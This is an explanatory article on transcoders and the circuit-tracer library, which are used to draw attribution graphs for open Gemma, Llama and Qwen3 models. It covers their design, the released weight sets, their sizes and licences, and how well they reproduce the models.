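# Open transcoder weights for Gemma, Llama and Qwen released with circuit-tracer

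## What a transcoder is and how attribution graphs use it

A transcoder is a neural network that imitates one part of a language model in a form that people can read more easily. In 2025 Michael Hanna, Mateusz Piotrowski and collaborators published transcoder weights for open language models from the Gemma (Google), Llama (Meta) and Qwen (Alibaba) families. The software library circuit-tracer and the website Neuronpedia use such weights to draw attribution graphs, which trace a model's prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) back through intermediate steps to the tokens of the prompt.

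### The MLP layer and its neurons

These models are all transformers, which carry a vector of numbers for each token through a stack of blocks. Each block changes the vector twice. First, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. Then an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer processes each token position separately. Each step adds its result to the vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything added since. Researchers call this vector the residual stream.

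Gemma-2-2B has 26 blocks and a residual stream 2,304 numbers wide. Each MLP layer computes 9,216 intermediate values, called neurons, from the residual stream and combines them into an output of 2,304 numbers. It is hard to explain such a layer by listing the active neurons and what each one stands for, because most neurons respond to many unrelated concepts. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), the paper that describes the library, gives the usual explanation, which is that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts share neurons. Neurons are also rarely exactly zero, which makes it hard to say when one is active. The standard view is therefore that neurons are a poor basis for analysis, though *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) argues that they are a better one than this view allows.

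### From neurons to features

A transcoder takes the same input as the MLP layer and predicts the same output, using many more units of which only a few are active at once. Write h for the MLP layer's input. The transcoder computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output = W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is the activation of one feature. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder direction, and the activation depends on how strongly h points in that direction. The matching column of W_dec is the feature's decoder direction, which the feature adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The vector z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h.

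To train one, researchers run the language model over a large body of text, record what goes into and comes out of the MLP layer, and adjust the four sets of parameters. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, minimised

‖MLP(h) − output‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all feature activations, weighted by the constant λ. Raising λ leaves fewer features active but makes the imitation less accurate.

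The function f turns weak or negative readings into zeros, and there are three common choices:

- ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone.
- JumpReLU also zeroes positive values below a threshold, which training adjusts for each feature.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes the rest, so it needs no sparsity penalty.

In a 2025 report by researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and Decode, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared the three and found all of them reasonable. JumpReLU did best in their cross-layer transcoders but took more tuning. TopK lets the trainer set the number of active features directly, but many features may end up dead, meaning they never activate.

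A feature has no label at first. To label it, a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it promotes. The weights alone can also suggest a label. Dunefsky and colleagues used them to compute which vocabulary tokens would most activate one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 small. The top five included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature is evidently for Polish and similar surnames.

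Sparse autoencoders, an older and better-known tool, use the same equations as transcoders but reconstruct their own input. They show which concepts are present at some point in the model but don't explain the MLP layer's nonlinear computation. A transcoder replaces that computation, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how much one feature contributes to another in a later layer.

### Per-layer, cross-layer and skip transcoders

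A per-layer transcoder (PLT) takes one MLP layer's input and predicts that layer's output, as in the equations above. Gemma-2-2B needs 26 of them, and a researcher can train each one separately.

In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) a feature still reads at one layer, but it has a separate decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction at layer ℓ adds up contributions from all features at or below it:

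output_ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) z_k, summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ

CLTs are meant to make graphs shorter. Models often amplify the same information at layer after layer, and PLTs need a new feature each time. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". The PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features at layer 1. On a capital-city analogy, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 steps with PLTs and 2.3 with a CLT.

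The extra decoders make CLTs take more compute and memory to train. In a 26-layer model, a CLT feature has 13.5 decoder directions on average, compared with one for a PLT feature, and the trainer has to hold all the layers in memory together. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2B Gemma 2 model takes roughly 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU. They also found that CLTs did at least as well as PLTs for the same training compute, because a CLT needs fewer features to reach a given quality.

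A less visible drawback of the shortcut is that it may omit steps the original model takes. In the Copenhagen example, the PLT graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, and the CLT graph did not. If the original model works that way, the CLT graph is tidier but less accurate.

A skip transcoder is a PLT with an added linear path from input to output:

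output = W_dec z + W_skip h + b_dec

The extra matrix handles the roughly linear part of the MLP layer and leaves the rest to the features. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reported that skip transcoders scored higher on automated interpretability than sparse autoencoders and harmed the model's predictions less when patched in. The gain is doubtful for attribution graphs. Lindsey and colleagues found that the skip path lowered reconstruction error on GPT-2 without producing better graphs, and they suspect that it also passes along the errors of earlier layers. The skip path helped somewhat on Llama-3.2-1B, though less than a CLT did.

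### From prompt to attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues designed the procedure that circuit-tracer implements. It explains one prediction on one prompt.

1. **Substitute.** The program runs the model on the prompt and puts transcoders in place of the MLP layers. At each layer and token it adds an error term, the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's version. With these corrections the substitute reproduces the original model's output exactly on this prompt.
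2. **Freeze.** The program holds two further quantities at the values they took in that run: the attention patterns (the weights that set how much each token position draws from each earlier one) and the denominators by which normalisation steps rescale the residual stream. What remains between one feature's output and another feature's input is purely linear.
3. **Compute the edges.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likeliest next tokens (at most ten, or fewer if they already cover 95% of the probability). The edge from a source feature to a target feature is

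   edge = a × (e · J d)

   where a is the source's activation, d its decoder direction, e the target's encoder direction, and J the frozen linear path between them, summed over every route through attention heads and the residual stream. With a CLT, the calculation adds up the source's decoders at every layer it writes to before the target. One backward pass from a target yields all its incoming edges.
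4. **Prune.** The full graph can have millions of edges, so the program ranks nodes by their influence on the output and drops the weakest.

This example calculates the weight of one edge, using invented numbers and a residual stream with only two dimensions. A feature on the third token has activation 2 and decoder direction (3, 1), so it writes (6, 2) to the residual stream. The target feature is on the fifth token, so the signal must pass through an attention head to reach it. The head's fixed matrix doubles the first number and discards the second, giving (12, 0), and its frozen attention weight of 0.5 reduces that to (6, 0). Dividing by the frozen normalisation denominator of 3 gives (2, 0). The target's encoder direction is (0.7, −0.4), so the edge weight is 0.7 × 2 − 0.4 × 0 = 1.4.

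Suppose the target has no bias and two other incoming edges, 0.4 from another feature and 0.3 from an error node. Its value before f is applied is then 2.1, of which the first feature contributes two thirds and the error node one seventh.

To prune the graph, the program takes the absolute value of every edge, scales each node's incoming edges to sum to 1, and puts the results in a matrix A. Aᵏ covers paths of k edges, so the sum A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives each node's influence on every other node over all paths. By default, Ameisen and colleagues kept the nodes that carry about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically left 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

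### Measuring a transcoder

L0 is the average number of features active on one token. A low L0 makes the graph easier to read, but Lindsey and colleagues advise against relying on training for all the sparsity. In their tests, the best graphs came from transcoders with five to ten times more active features than the final graph should have, and pruning removed the surplus.

FVU, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the squared reconstruction error divided by the variance of the true MLP output. An FVU of 0 means the transcoder reproduces the MLP output perfectly, and an FVU of 1 means it does no better than always predicting the average output.

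KL divergence compares whole models. The researcher swaps in every transcoder at once, without error terms, and compares the next-token probabilities Q with the original model's P:

KL = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

Zero means identical predictions. The test is hard because each transcoder now receives input that the ones below it have already distorted. For the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the top token matched the original model's only half the time on prompts chosen to be non-trivial.

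The replacement score measures the attribution graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines it as the fraction of paths from prompt to output, weighted by strength, that run entirely through features. Paths that start at an error node lower the score. The completeness score is less strict. It measures the share of each node's direct input that comes from features or tokens, and weights the nodes by influence.

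The replacement score falls sharply as chains get longer. If error nodes supply a fifth of the input at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps and 41% after four. This is probably why, on one prompt from Ameisen et al., a CLT and a set of PLTs had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78) but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37.

One of these measures can improve while another gets worse. When Lindsey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 skip transcoders to match the model's predictions, KL divergence improved substantially, from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score worsened slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat FVU and the replacement score as measures of reconstruction, and KL divergence as a measure of whether the transcoder can perform the original component's function.

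A graph can be no better than its transcoders. The exact match in step 1 does not show that the transcoders are good, because it includes whatever computation the error nodes carry, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and nobody could trace where the refusal came from.

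Even a transcoder that reconstructs the output perfectly could compute it by a different mechanism from the original model's. Researchers can test for this by changing a feature's activation in the original model and checking whether the effects match the graph. In the 18-layer model, the graph's estimates of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of turning the first feature off. This is good enough for generating hypotheses, but predictions of effects many layers later were much less accurate.

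### What frozen attention leaves out

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, describe the edges as exact given the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators. A graph therefore shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the attention head attended where it did.

Sometimes the main thing to explain is why an attention head attends to a particular token, and an attribution graph doesn't show this. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model predicts "Sally" because an attention head attends to what followed "Aunt" the last time. The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku only had edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found the same problem with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph linked the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of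 options but left out the step that singled out 1945. They call their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

### Where the open weights came from

Others had proposed transcoders before 2024, but Dunefsky and colleagues were the first to study them in depth and to build circuits from them, on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. In a blind comparison on one of those models, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 from a sparse autoencoder. The difference is too small to mean much, but the result suggested that transcoder features are no harder to interpret.

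Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* on 27 March 2025, with a companion paper of case studies on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both papers studied models with closed weights, so outsiders could read the graphs but could not make new ones or run their own interventions. To do that, they needed an open model, transcoders for all its MLP layers, and a public implementation of the algorithm, which according to Hanna and colleagues did not exist when they began.

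Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced the circuit-tracer library on 29 May 2025. Hanna and Piotrowski had built it in the Anthropic Fellows programme, with Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey as mentors, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. The announcement showed results on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with the Gemma transcoders taken from the earlier Gemma Scope project. Support for Qwen3 came later.

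## The released sets and how they were trained

The weights are on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. The Gemma and Llama sets are under the account mntss, and the Qwen3 sets are under mwhanna. Neuronpedia lists the sets it hosts as Hanna and Piotrowski's *Circuit Tracer Transcoders*. In the table, width is the number of features per layer, and a dash marks an unknown entry.

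| Model | Repository | Design | Activation | Width | Released | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | mntss/gemma-scope-transcoders | PLT | JumpReLU | 16,384 | August 2024 (Google's original) | CC-BY-4.0 (Google's original) |
| Gemma-2-2B | mntss/skip-transcoders-gemma-2-2b | skip PLT | probably TopK | 131,072 | — | — |
| Gemma-2-2B | mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-426k | CLT | ReLU or JumpReLU | 16,384 | August 2025 | — |
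| Gemma-2-2B | mntss/clt-gemma-2-2b-2.5M | CLT | ReLU | 98,304 | by November 2025 | — |
| Llama-3.2-1B | mntss/transcoder-Llama-3.2-1B | skip PLT | TopK | 131,072 | probably May 2025 | — |
| Llama-3.2-1B | mntss/clt-llama-3.2-1b-524k | CLT | ReLU or JumpReLU | 32,768 | August 2025 | — |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | five mwhanna repositories | PLT | ReLU or JumpReLU | 163,840 | August 2025 | MIT |

Some of the dates are approximate. The library's launch announcement in May 2025 included results on Llama, so the Llama per-layer set probably dates from then. Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia announced CLTs for Gemma and Llama on 6 August 2025, along with a version of circuit-tracer that supported them (Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*). He didn't say whether both Gemma sizes were out yet, but the library paper listed both in November.

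Only Google's weights and the Qwen3 sets have clear licences, and both allow free reuse with credit. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the CLTs with the author's permission, which suggests that those repositories carry no open licence. It would be safer to ask the author before redistributing the CLTs.

### The Gemma weights that came from Google

Google DeepMind trained the Gemma set that most people have used. It is part of *Gemma Scope* (2024), a large release of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models that also included one suite of transcoders for the base Gemma-2-2B model.

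The repackaged version, mntss's *gemma-scope-transcoders*, seems to contain no weights. Its configuration file is 2.59 kB, or about 100 bytes per layer, which is enough for one file path each. It also has a folder with one file per layer, but the files for the first few layers listed range from 128 to 166 MB. Weight files for layers of equal width would all be the same size, so the folder more likely holds the example texts for each feature. The configuration file presumably points the library to Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, which has one folder per layer. For layer 8, Neuronpedia gives the path as "width_16k/average_l0_52", meaning about 16,000 features, of which an average of 52 are active on each token.

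Much of the early work with circuit-tracer therefore used transcoders that Google trained. The library's shortcut "gemma" loads these weights, and in June 2025 they were the only ones Neuronpedia could use to make new graphs. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had made almost 5,000 graphs by then.

The other per-layer set for Gemma has eight times as many features and an added skip path. Hanna and colleagues don't list it in the library paper or in their documentation. Most public information about it comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who used it in one comparison.

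### What the names and widths mean

The number in a CLT's name is the total over all layers:

- 26 layers × 16,384 features = 425,984 (426k)
- 26 layers × 98,304 features = 2,555,904 (2.5M)
- 16 layers × 32,768 features = 524,288 (524k)

The 426k CLT has only 16,384 features per layer, the same as the Gemma Scope set and 1.8 times the number of neurons in the MLP layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, apparently relative to the number of MLP neurons, because a narrow transcoder may just learn an imperfect copy of the neurons. These two Gemma sets are below four, and the Llama CLT is exactly four. The rule may be too strict for CLTs, though, since a CLT also uses features from earlier layers to reconstruct each MLP output.

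A CLT has far more parameters than its width suggests. Gemma's 26 layers make 26 + 25 + … + 1 = 351 pairs of source and target layers, each with its own decoder matrix of 2,304 numbers per feature:

351 × 16,384 × 2,304 ≈ 13.2 billion decoder parameters

The encoders add about 1 billion more parameters, making the smaller of the two Gemma CLTs several times the size of the model it describes. The Gemma Scope set has the same number of features but about 2 billion parameters. The 2.5M CLT is six times as wide as the 426k one and has about 85 billion parameters, which would take up about 170 GB at two bytes each.

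### The Qwen3 sets

The five Qwen3 sets have the same width, 163,840 features per layer, although the models differ greatly in size:

| Model | Repository | Layers | Input size | Features per input dimension | Transcoder parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | qwen3-0.6b-transcoders-lowl0 | 28 | 1,024 | 160 | 9.4 billion |
| 1.7B | qwen3-1.7b-transcoders-lowl0 | 28 | 2,048 | 80 | 18.8 billion |
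| 4B | qwen3-4b-transcoders | 36 | 2,560 | 64 | 30.2 billion |
| 8B | qwen3-8b-transcoders | 36 | 4,096 | 40 | 48.3 billion |
| 14B | qwen3-14b-transcoders-lowl0 | 40 | 5,120 | 32 | 67.1 billion |

Relative to input size, the 14B model has a fifth as many features as the 0.6B model. Some of the smaller models' features may be unnecessary. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked one layer in each model, about two thirds of the way through, and found that 85% of the features in the 1.7B set fired at least once, compared with 99% in the 14B set.

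This complicates comparisons between the models. Hanna and Ameisen used all five sets to study how planning changes with model size, and differences between their graphs could come partly from the transcoders. They applied the sets to the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, whereas the Gemma and Llama sets are for base models.

Three of the five names in mwhanna's *Qwen-3 Transcoders* collection end in "lowl0", which must mean low L0. This suggests that the team trained more than one version for those models and put the sparser one in the collection. The suffix doesn't mean that these three sets are sparser than the other two. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured an L0 of 56 for the 14B set, which has the suffix, and 35 for the 4B set, which doesn't. But they write all the repository names without the suffix, so they may have measured a different version of the 14B set.

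### Why the library leaves decoders on disk

Most of these sets are too large to fit on one graphics card alongside the model, but the program doesn't need all the weights at once. It multiplies the input by the whole encoder to find which features are active, then needs decoder directions only for those features. A typical token activates a few dozen features per layer, out of tens of thousands or more.

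Hanna and colleagues therefore built the library to keep the decoders on disk and load them onto the GPU only when needed. According to their paper, this keeps memory use close to that of the model alone. Loading them this way depends on SafeTensors, a file format that lets a program read part of a stored array without loading the rest. Weights in another layout need converting first, but the library can convert them once and save the result.

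The saving is largest for CLTs, because decoders make up 93% of the 426k Gemma CLT but only half of a PLT. For Qwen3 14B, the encoders alone have about 34 billion parameters and take up 67 GB at two bytes per parameter, while Hanna and colleagues suggest up to 40 GB of GPU memory for the larger models. This is presumably why the library can also load encoders piece by piece.

### Training data, code and compute

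Google reports that it trained the Gemma Scope transcoders the same way as its sparse autoencoders for MLP outputs, with two changes because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector. It also published code for loading Gemma-2-2B with some of its weights folded together, as these transcoders require.

Little documentation exists for the team's own sets. The library paper attributes the training to its authors, but gives no training data, token count, loss function, sparsity penalty or compute. The 24-byte model card in mwhanna's *qwen3-4b-transcoders* contains only the MIT licence. Researchers who use the CLTs have little to refer to beyond the files, and *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), a study of how models plan rhymes, cites the CLTs by repository name.

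In the announcement of the CLTs, Lin lists them among the products of the joint project behind the report by Lindsey and colleagues. Four teams in that project trained and compared eleven types of transcoder. Lin also lists clt-training, a code library that EleutherAI wrote for training CLTs with few GPUs, but he doesn't say whether the team used it for the released sets. The closest compute figure is an estimate by Ameisen and colleagues for a CLT of similar size on the same Gemma model, and the actual run may have used more or less compute.

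Shabalin and Piotrowski publish a detailed recipe, with a dataset (SmolLM2), learning rates and a sparsity penalty. It covers only the transcoders they trained for their own experiments, not the open weights, although Piotrowski worked on those too.

Those experiments show how much the missing details can matter. One comparison used two codebases to train TopK transcoders on the same text and the same layer of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoders had about a million features, of which 64 could be active at once. After training, 895,000 features still fired on a test sample with one codebase, but only 111,000 did with the other. One difference between the codebases was the initial size of the encoder weights, the sort of detail a short model card would leave out even if it covered data and compute.

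To illustrate features in the Qwen3 4B set, Neuronpedia used 16,384 passages of 128 tokens from a version of the Pile, a public text collection, with the copyrighted parts removed. Neuronpedia's overview page for layer 10 lists this collection under "Dataset", and a reader could easily mistake it for the training data. The pages for single features label the same line as part of the dashboard.

The sample contains about 2.1 million tokens. A feature that fires once per million tokens would fire about twice in the sample, so the labels of rare features may be unreliable.

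### The conflict over activation functions

The two papers that describe these sets in the most detail differ on the function f that determines which features are active, even though Piotrowski is an author of both. In November 2025, Hanna and colleagues listed the Llama, Qwen3 and CLT sets as ReLU. In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski listed the Qwen3 sets, the Llama CLT and the 426k Gemma CLT as JumpReLU, but in an appendix they call the Gemma CLT a ReLU transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't cover the 2.5M CLT, so its entry in the table above comes only from the library paper.

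The release doesn't state an activation function for the Llama per-layer set, so Shabalin and Piotrowski compared two. The set had an FVU of 0.15 with TopK and 0.99 with ReLU, which means the ReLU reconstruction was almost useless. It is hard to see how a set trained with ReLU could do that badly, so the library paper is almost certainly wrong about the activation function. Shabalin and Piotrowski also assumed TopK for the Gemma skip set, but didn't test it.

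The gap is so large because of how TopK training works. The Llama set has 131,072 features per layer and keeps about 32 on each token. TopK discards the others, so nothing in training pushes down their small positive values. ReLU would keep those values, so if one in a hundred of the unused features had a positive value, about 1,300 of them would add their decoder directions to the output and overwhelm the contribution of the 32 that TopK keeps.

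A user who made this mistake might not notice, because an attribution graph's error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and the substitute model would still match the original's output exactly. In the graph, however, error nodes would carry most of the influence. Computing the FVU on a little text before drawing any graphs is safer.

Confusing ReLU with JumpReLU is probably less harmful and is easier to check. JumpReLU with every threshold at zero is the same as ReLU. If the Qwen3 sets use JumpReLU, each layer's file should contain 163,840 thresholds. Code that ignored them would leave weakly active features on, which would clutter the graph and make the reconstruction worse. The weights file may not show whether a set uses TopK, because k is a single number that need not be stored there.

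The Llama per-layer set has a skip path, although Hanna and colleagues list it as an ordinary PLT. Code that loads these weights without the library and drops the skip matrix loses the linear part of the reconstruction. EleutherAI hosts what appears to be a copy under the clearer name *Llama-3.2-1B-mntss-skip-transcoder*.

The sets also take their input from different points in the model. The CLTs read the residual stream before the normalisation step that precedes each MLP layer, so Neuronpedia labels the wide Gemma CLT "Resid Mid". The Qwen3 4B set reads the MLP layer's input after normalisation. Circuit-tracer gets these locations from a configuration file that accompanies the weights.

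## How well the transcoders reproduce the models

The most extensive tests of these sets come from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who asked what transcoders offer that a model's own neurons don't. The tests are not independent, because Piotrowski helped make the sets, but the results are not very favorable to the sets. The tests cover four of the five Qwen3 sets, the Llama CLT, the smaller Gemma CLT and, for some measures, the two skip sets. They don't cover the 2.5M CLT or Google's weights for Gemma-2-2B, which most people have used.

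In the table, L0 and the share of neuron features (features that nearly copy a single neuron) come from one layer, two thirds of the way through the model. AUC measures how well one feature or one neuron detects a concept. A dash marks a missing value.

| Set | Median replacement score | L0 | AUC, one feature | AUC, one neuron | Activations from neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | — | 19 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 47% |
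| Qwen3 4B | — | 35 | 0.819 | 0.864 | 56% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.49 | 44 | 0.829 | 0.876 | 57% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.40 | 56 | — | — | 58% |
| Gemma CLT, 426k | 0.66 (probably this set) | 9 | — | — | 49% |
| Llama CLT, 524k | 0.66 (probably this set) | 7 | — | — | 38% |
| Gemma skip set | — | — | 0.802 | 0.872 | — |
| Llama skip set | — | 32 | 0.817 | 0.861 | 55% |

### Replacement scores and sparsity

To measure replacement scores, Shabalin and Piotrowski drew attribution graphs for up to 200 prompts per model, or 90 for Qwen3 14B. The prompts were passages of 8 to 20 tokens from the Pile for which the model's top prediction was correct but not nearly certain. On Qwen3 14B the median score was 0.40, so in a typical graph about three fifths of the influence passes through error nodes.

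The Gemma and Llama scores are labeled only "mntss", which could refer to either the CLTs or the skip sets. They are probably for the CLTs, because neuron features make up about 38% of the late-layer nodes in the Llama graphs, the same as their share of activations in the Llama CLT, compared with 55% in the skip set. However, one appendix describes the graphs as using per-layer transcoders.

If these are the CLTs, their lead over the Qwen3 sets may come partly from the shorter paths in CLT graphs.

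Google's newer Gemma Scope 2 transcoders for Gemma 3 are a fairer comparison for the Qwen3 sets. Their scores fall from 0.62 on the 1B model to 0.49 on the 27B model, as expected for deeper models. But depth doesn't explain the low score on Qwen3 14B. Gemma 3 12B has more layers (48 versus 40), and its transcoders scored 0.50 with fewer active features (an L0 of 47 versus 56). Width may partly explain the difference, since the Gemma set has about 68 features per input dimension and the Qwen3 14B set has 32.

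The L0 figures for CLTs and PLTs aren't directly comparable. In the Gemma CLT, about nine features are active on each token at the layer tested, but features from the 17 layers below also contribute to that layer's output. If each of those layers also had nine active features, 162 features would contribute in total.

### Two problems with older Llama graphs

A bug in circuit-tracer made the Llama skip set look worse than it is. According to the version 0.3.1 release notes by Hanna and colleagues (14 January 2026), the library had ignored the skip path when it computed error nodes, so each error node also contained what the skip path had reproduced correctly. This made the error nodes and their outgoing edges too large, and pruning may have dropped some features as a result.

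The other problem is less certain. Circuit-tracer did not support TopK transcoders until version 0.5.0, in April 2026. If the Llama skip set uses TopK, as its reconstruction error indicates, earlier versions presumably ran it with ReLU, and error nodes should have dominated the graphs. That is hard to reconcile with the Llama results in the launch announcement, and nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy. It would be safest to check which activation function the configuration file specifies, then redraw old Llama graphs with a current version.

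### Tests by other groups

In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report much better results for the Qwen3 sets. They used 50 prompts for each of three tasks in which a model stores, updates or retrieves facts about a user. The substitute model's top token matched the original's on 97.3% of prompts for the 4B and 8B models and on 98.7% for the 0.6B and 14B models. The KL divergence was below 0.003 for all four. They concluded that poor transcoders could not explain why the smallest model lacked some of the circuits they found in larger ones.

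These figures are probably weak evidence of how well the transcoders reproduce the models. Mao and colleagues don't state whether they left out the error terms, but their definition of the substitute model elsewhere in the paper includes them. With error terms, the match should be exact apart from rounding, and they ran the models in a low-precision number format. Without error terms, near-perfect agreement would be surprising, because Anthropic's largest CLT fell far short of it.

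In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate*, Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026) gave the Gemma and Llama CLTs a harder test by keeping only the most important features on each prompt and measuring how much of the model's behaviour remained. In one task, a sentence mentions two people and repeats one of the names, and the model has to supply the other. The score is the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one, rescaled so that a corrupted baseline scores 0 and the full model scores 1.

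| Features kept | Gemma: score | Gemma: KL | Llama: score | Llama: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.12 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

Even 200 features, already a lot for a person to read, recovered only about half of the behaviour on a short, well-studied task. Results also varied widely between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.46 for Gemma at 200 features. The test used heavily pruned CLTs, and the complete sets should do better. The choice of features also made a large difference. It took about 4,000 active features chosen at random to match the KL divergence of the best 100.

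Chen and colleagues also switched features off one at a time. On average, only 185 features in the Gemma CLT and 255 in the Llama CLT affected the output. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. For example, the Llama CLT has one feature for tokens that begin with J and another for "Jacob", and their combined effect is smaller than the sum of their separate effects. A feature may therefore still contribute to the output even if switching it off alone changes nothing.

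### Detecting concepts with one feature

Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared how well single features and single neurons detect concepts, using 113 yes-or-no classification tasks on topics such as sentiment, toxicity, language and factual recall. At each layer, they picked the feature whose average activation differed most between positive and negative training examples and fitted a simple classifier to it. They did the same with neurons, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They reported the AUC for the best layer, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

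Classifiers using neurons outperformed those using transcoder features on all five of the released sets tested. On Qwen3 8B, neurons did better on 83 tasks and worse on 13, with the rest roughly tied. The gap was widest for the Gemma skip set, and it narrowed when the classifier could use more units. With 16 units on Qwen3 8B, neurons scored 0.921 and features 0.900.

This is a poor result for the transcoders, but it doesn't show that neurons are easier to interpret. A classifier can use a weak signal from a neuron that also responds to many other things. Another test in the same paper shows how misleading AUC can be. It used 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", on Gemma 3 4B. Neurons detected the pairs with an average AUC of 0.988, yet the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the pair. For features from Gemma Scope 2, the most strongly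 activating text contained the pair 76% of the time.

That advantage may not apply to the released Qwen3 sets, which Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't include in the word-pair test. For Qwen3 4B, they trained two transcoders of their own. An ordinary TopK transcoder had a matching feature for only 2.6% of pairs, compared with 21.7% for one trained so that its first features had to work without the rest.

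### Features that copy neurons

The central finding of Shabalin and Piotrowski is that many transcoder features closely resemble single neurons. The MLP layers in these models are gated, which means that each neuron multiplies two readings of the input, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function σ:

a = σ(w_gate · h) × (w_up · h)

The neuron responds mainly to the direction w_up + w_gate when its activation is strong and positive, and to w_up − w_gate when it is strong and negative. A transcoder feature counts as a neuron feature if its encoder has a cosine similarity above 0.6 with one of these directions and its decoder has the same with that neuron's output direction. Two random directions in the 2,560-dimensional residual stream of Qwen3 4B would almost never have a similarity above 0.1, so a match above 0.6 is not due to chance.

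At the layer tested in Qwen3 4B, 8% of features pass, but they fire so often that they produce 56% of all activations. In attribution graphs with 25 features kept per token, these features make up 46% of the nodes in the last third of Qwen3 8B and 53% in Qwen3 14B, compared with 27% and 22% in the first third.

A stricter threshold of 0.7 hardly changes the result for the three larger Qwen3 sets. Over the second half of each model, neuron features still produce an average of 51 to 55% of activations in these sets, compared with 35% for Gemma and 25% for Llama.

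Copying neurons suggests that these features reflect something real in the model, and it isn't a fault in itself. Shabalin and Piotrowski's more serious claim is that the other features may not correspond to anything stable in the MLP layer. Their three pieces of evidence all come from transcoders other than the released sets.

Researchers trained pairs of TopK transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and looked for features that appeared in both. With about 262,000 features per transcoder, roughly 20,400 were shared, and 12,600 of those were neuron features. Quadrupling the width added only 1,600 more shared features.

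One test compared how small changes to the input would change the output of the real MLP layer and of Google's transcoder for Gemma 3 4B. The two patterns of response, calculated for each input, had a cosine similarity of about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

In a TopK transcoder, training moved the encoders of neuron features completely away from their random initial directions. The encoders of other features kept much of their initial direction, with a median similarity of 0.48 to it.

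The retraining result depends heavily on the type of transcoder. In a JumpReLU transcoder of the same width, about 67,000 features reappeared after retraining, but only 13,000 of its features copied neurons, so at least four fifths of the stable features did not. Most of the active features in a JumpReLU transcoder also moved well away from their starting directions. The Qwen3 sets use ReLU or JumpReLU, so they may also contain many stable features that don't copy neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they haven't explained these features.

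A case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B also gives some reason to doubt the claim. The study used a different team's transcoder and found 87 features that write to the part of the residual stream involved in addition. Removing the 63 that most resembled neurons reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 75.2%. Removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect, and the study calls them artefacts of training. But removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, so the 24 apparently matter once the others are gone.

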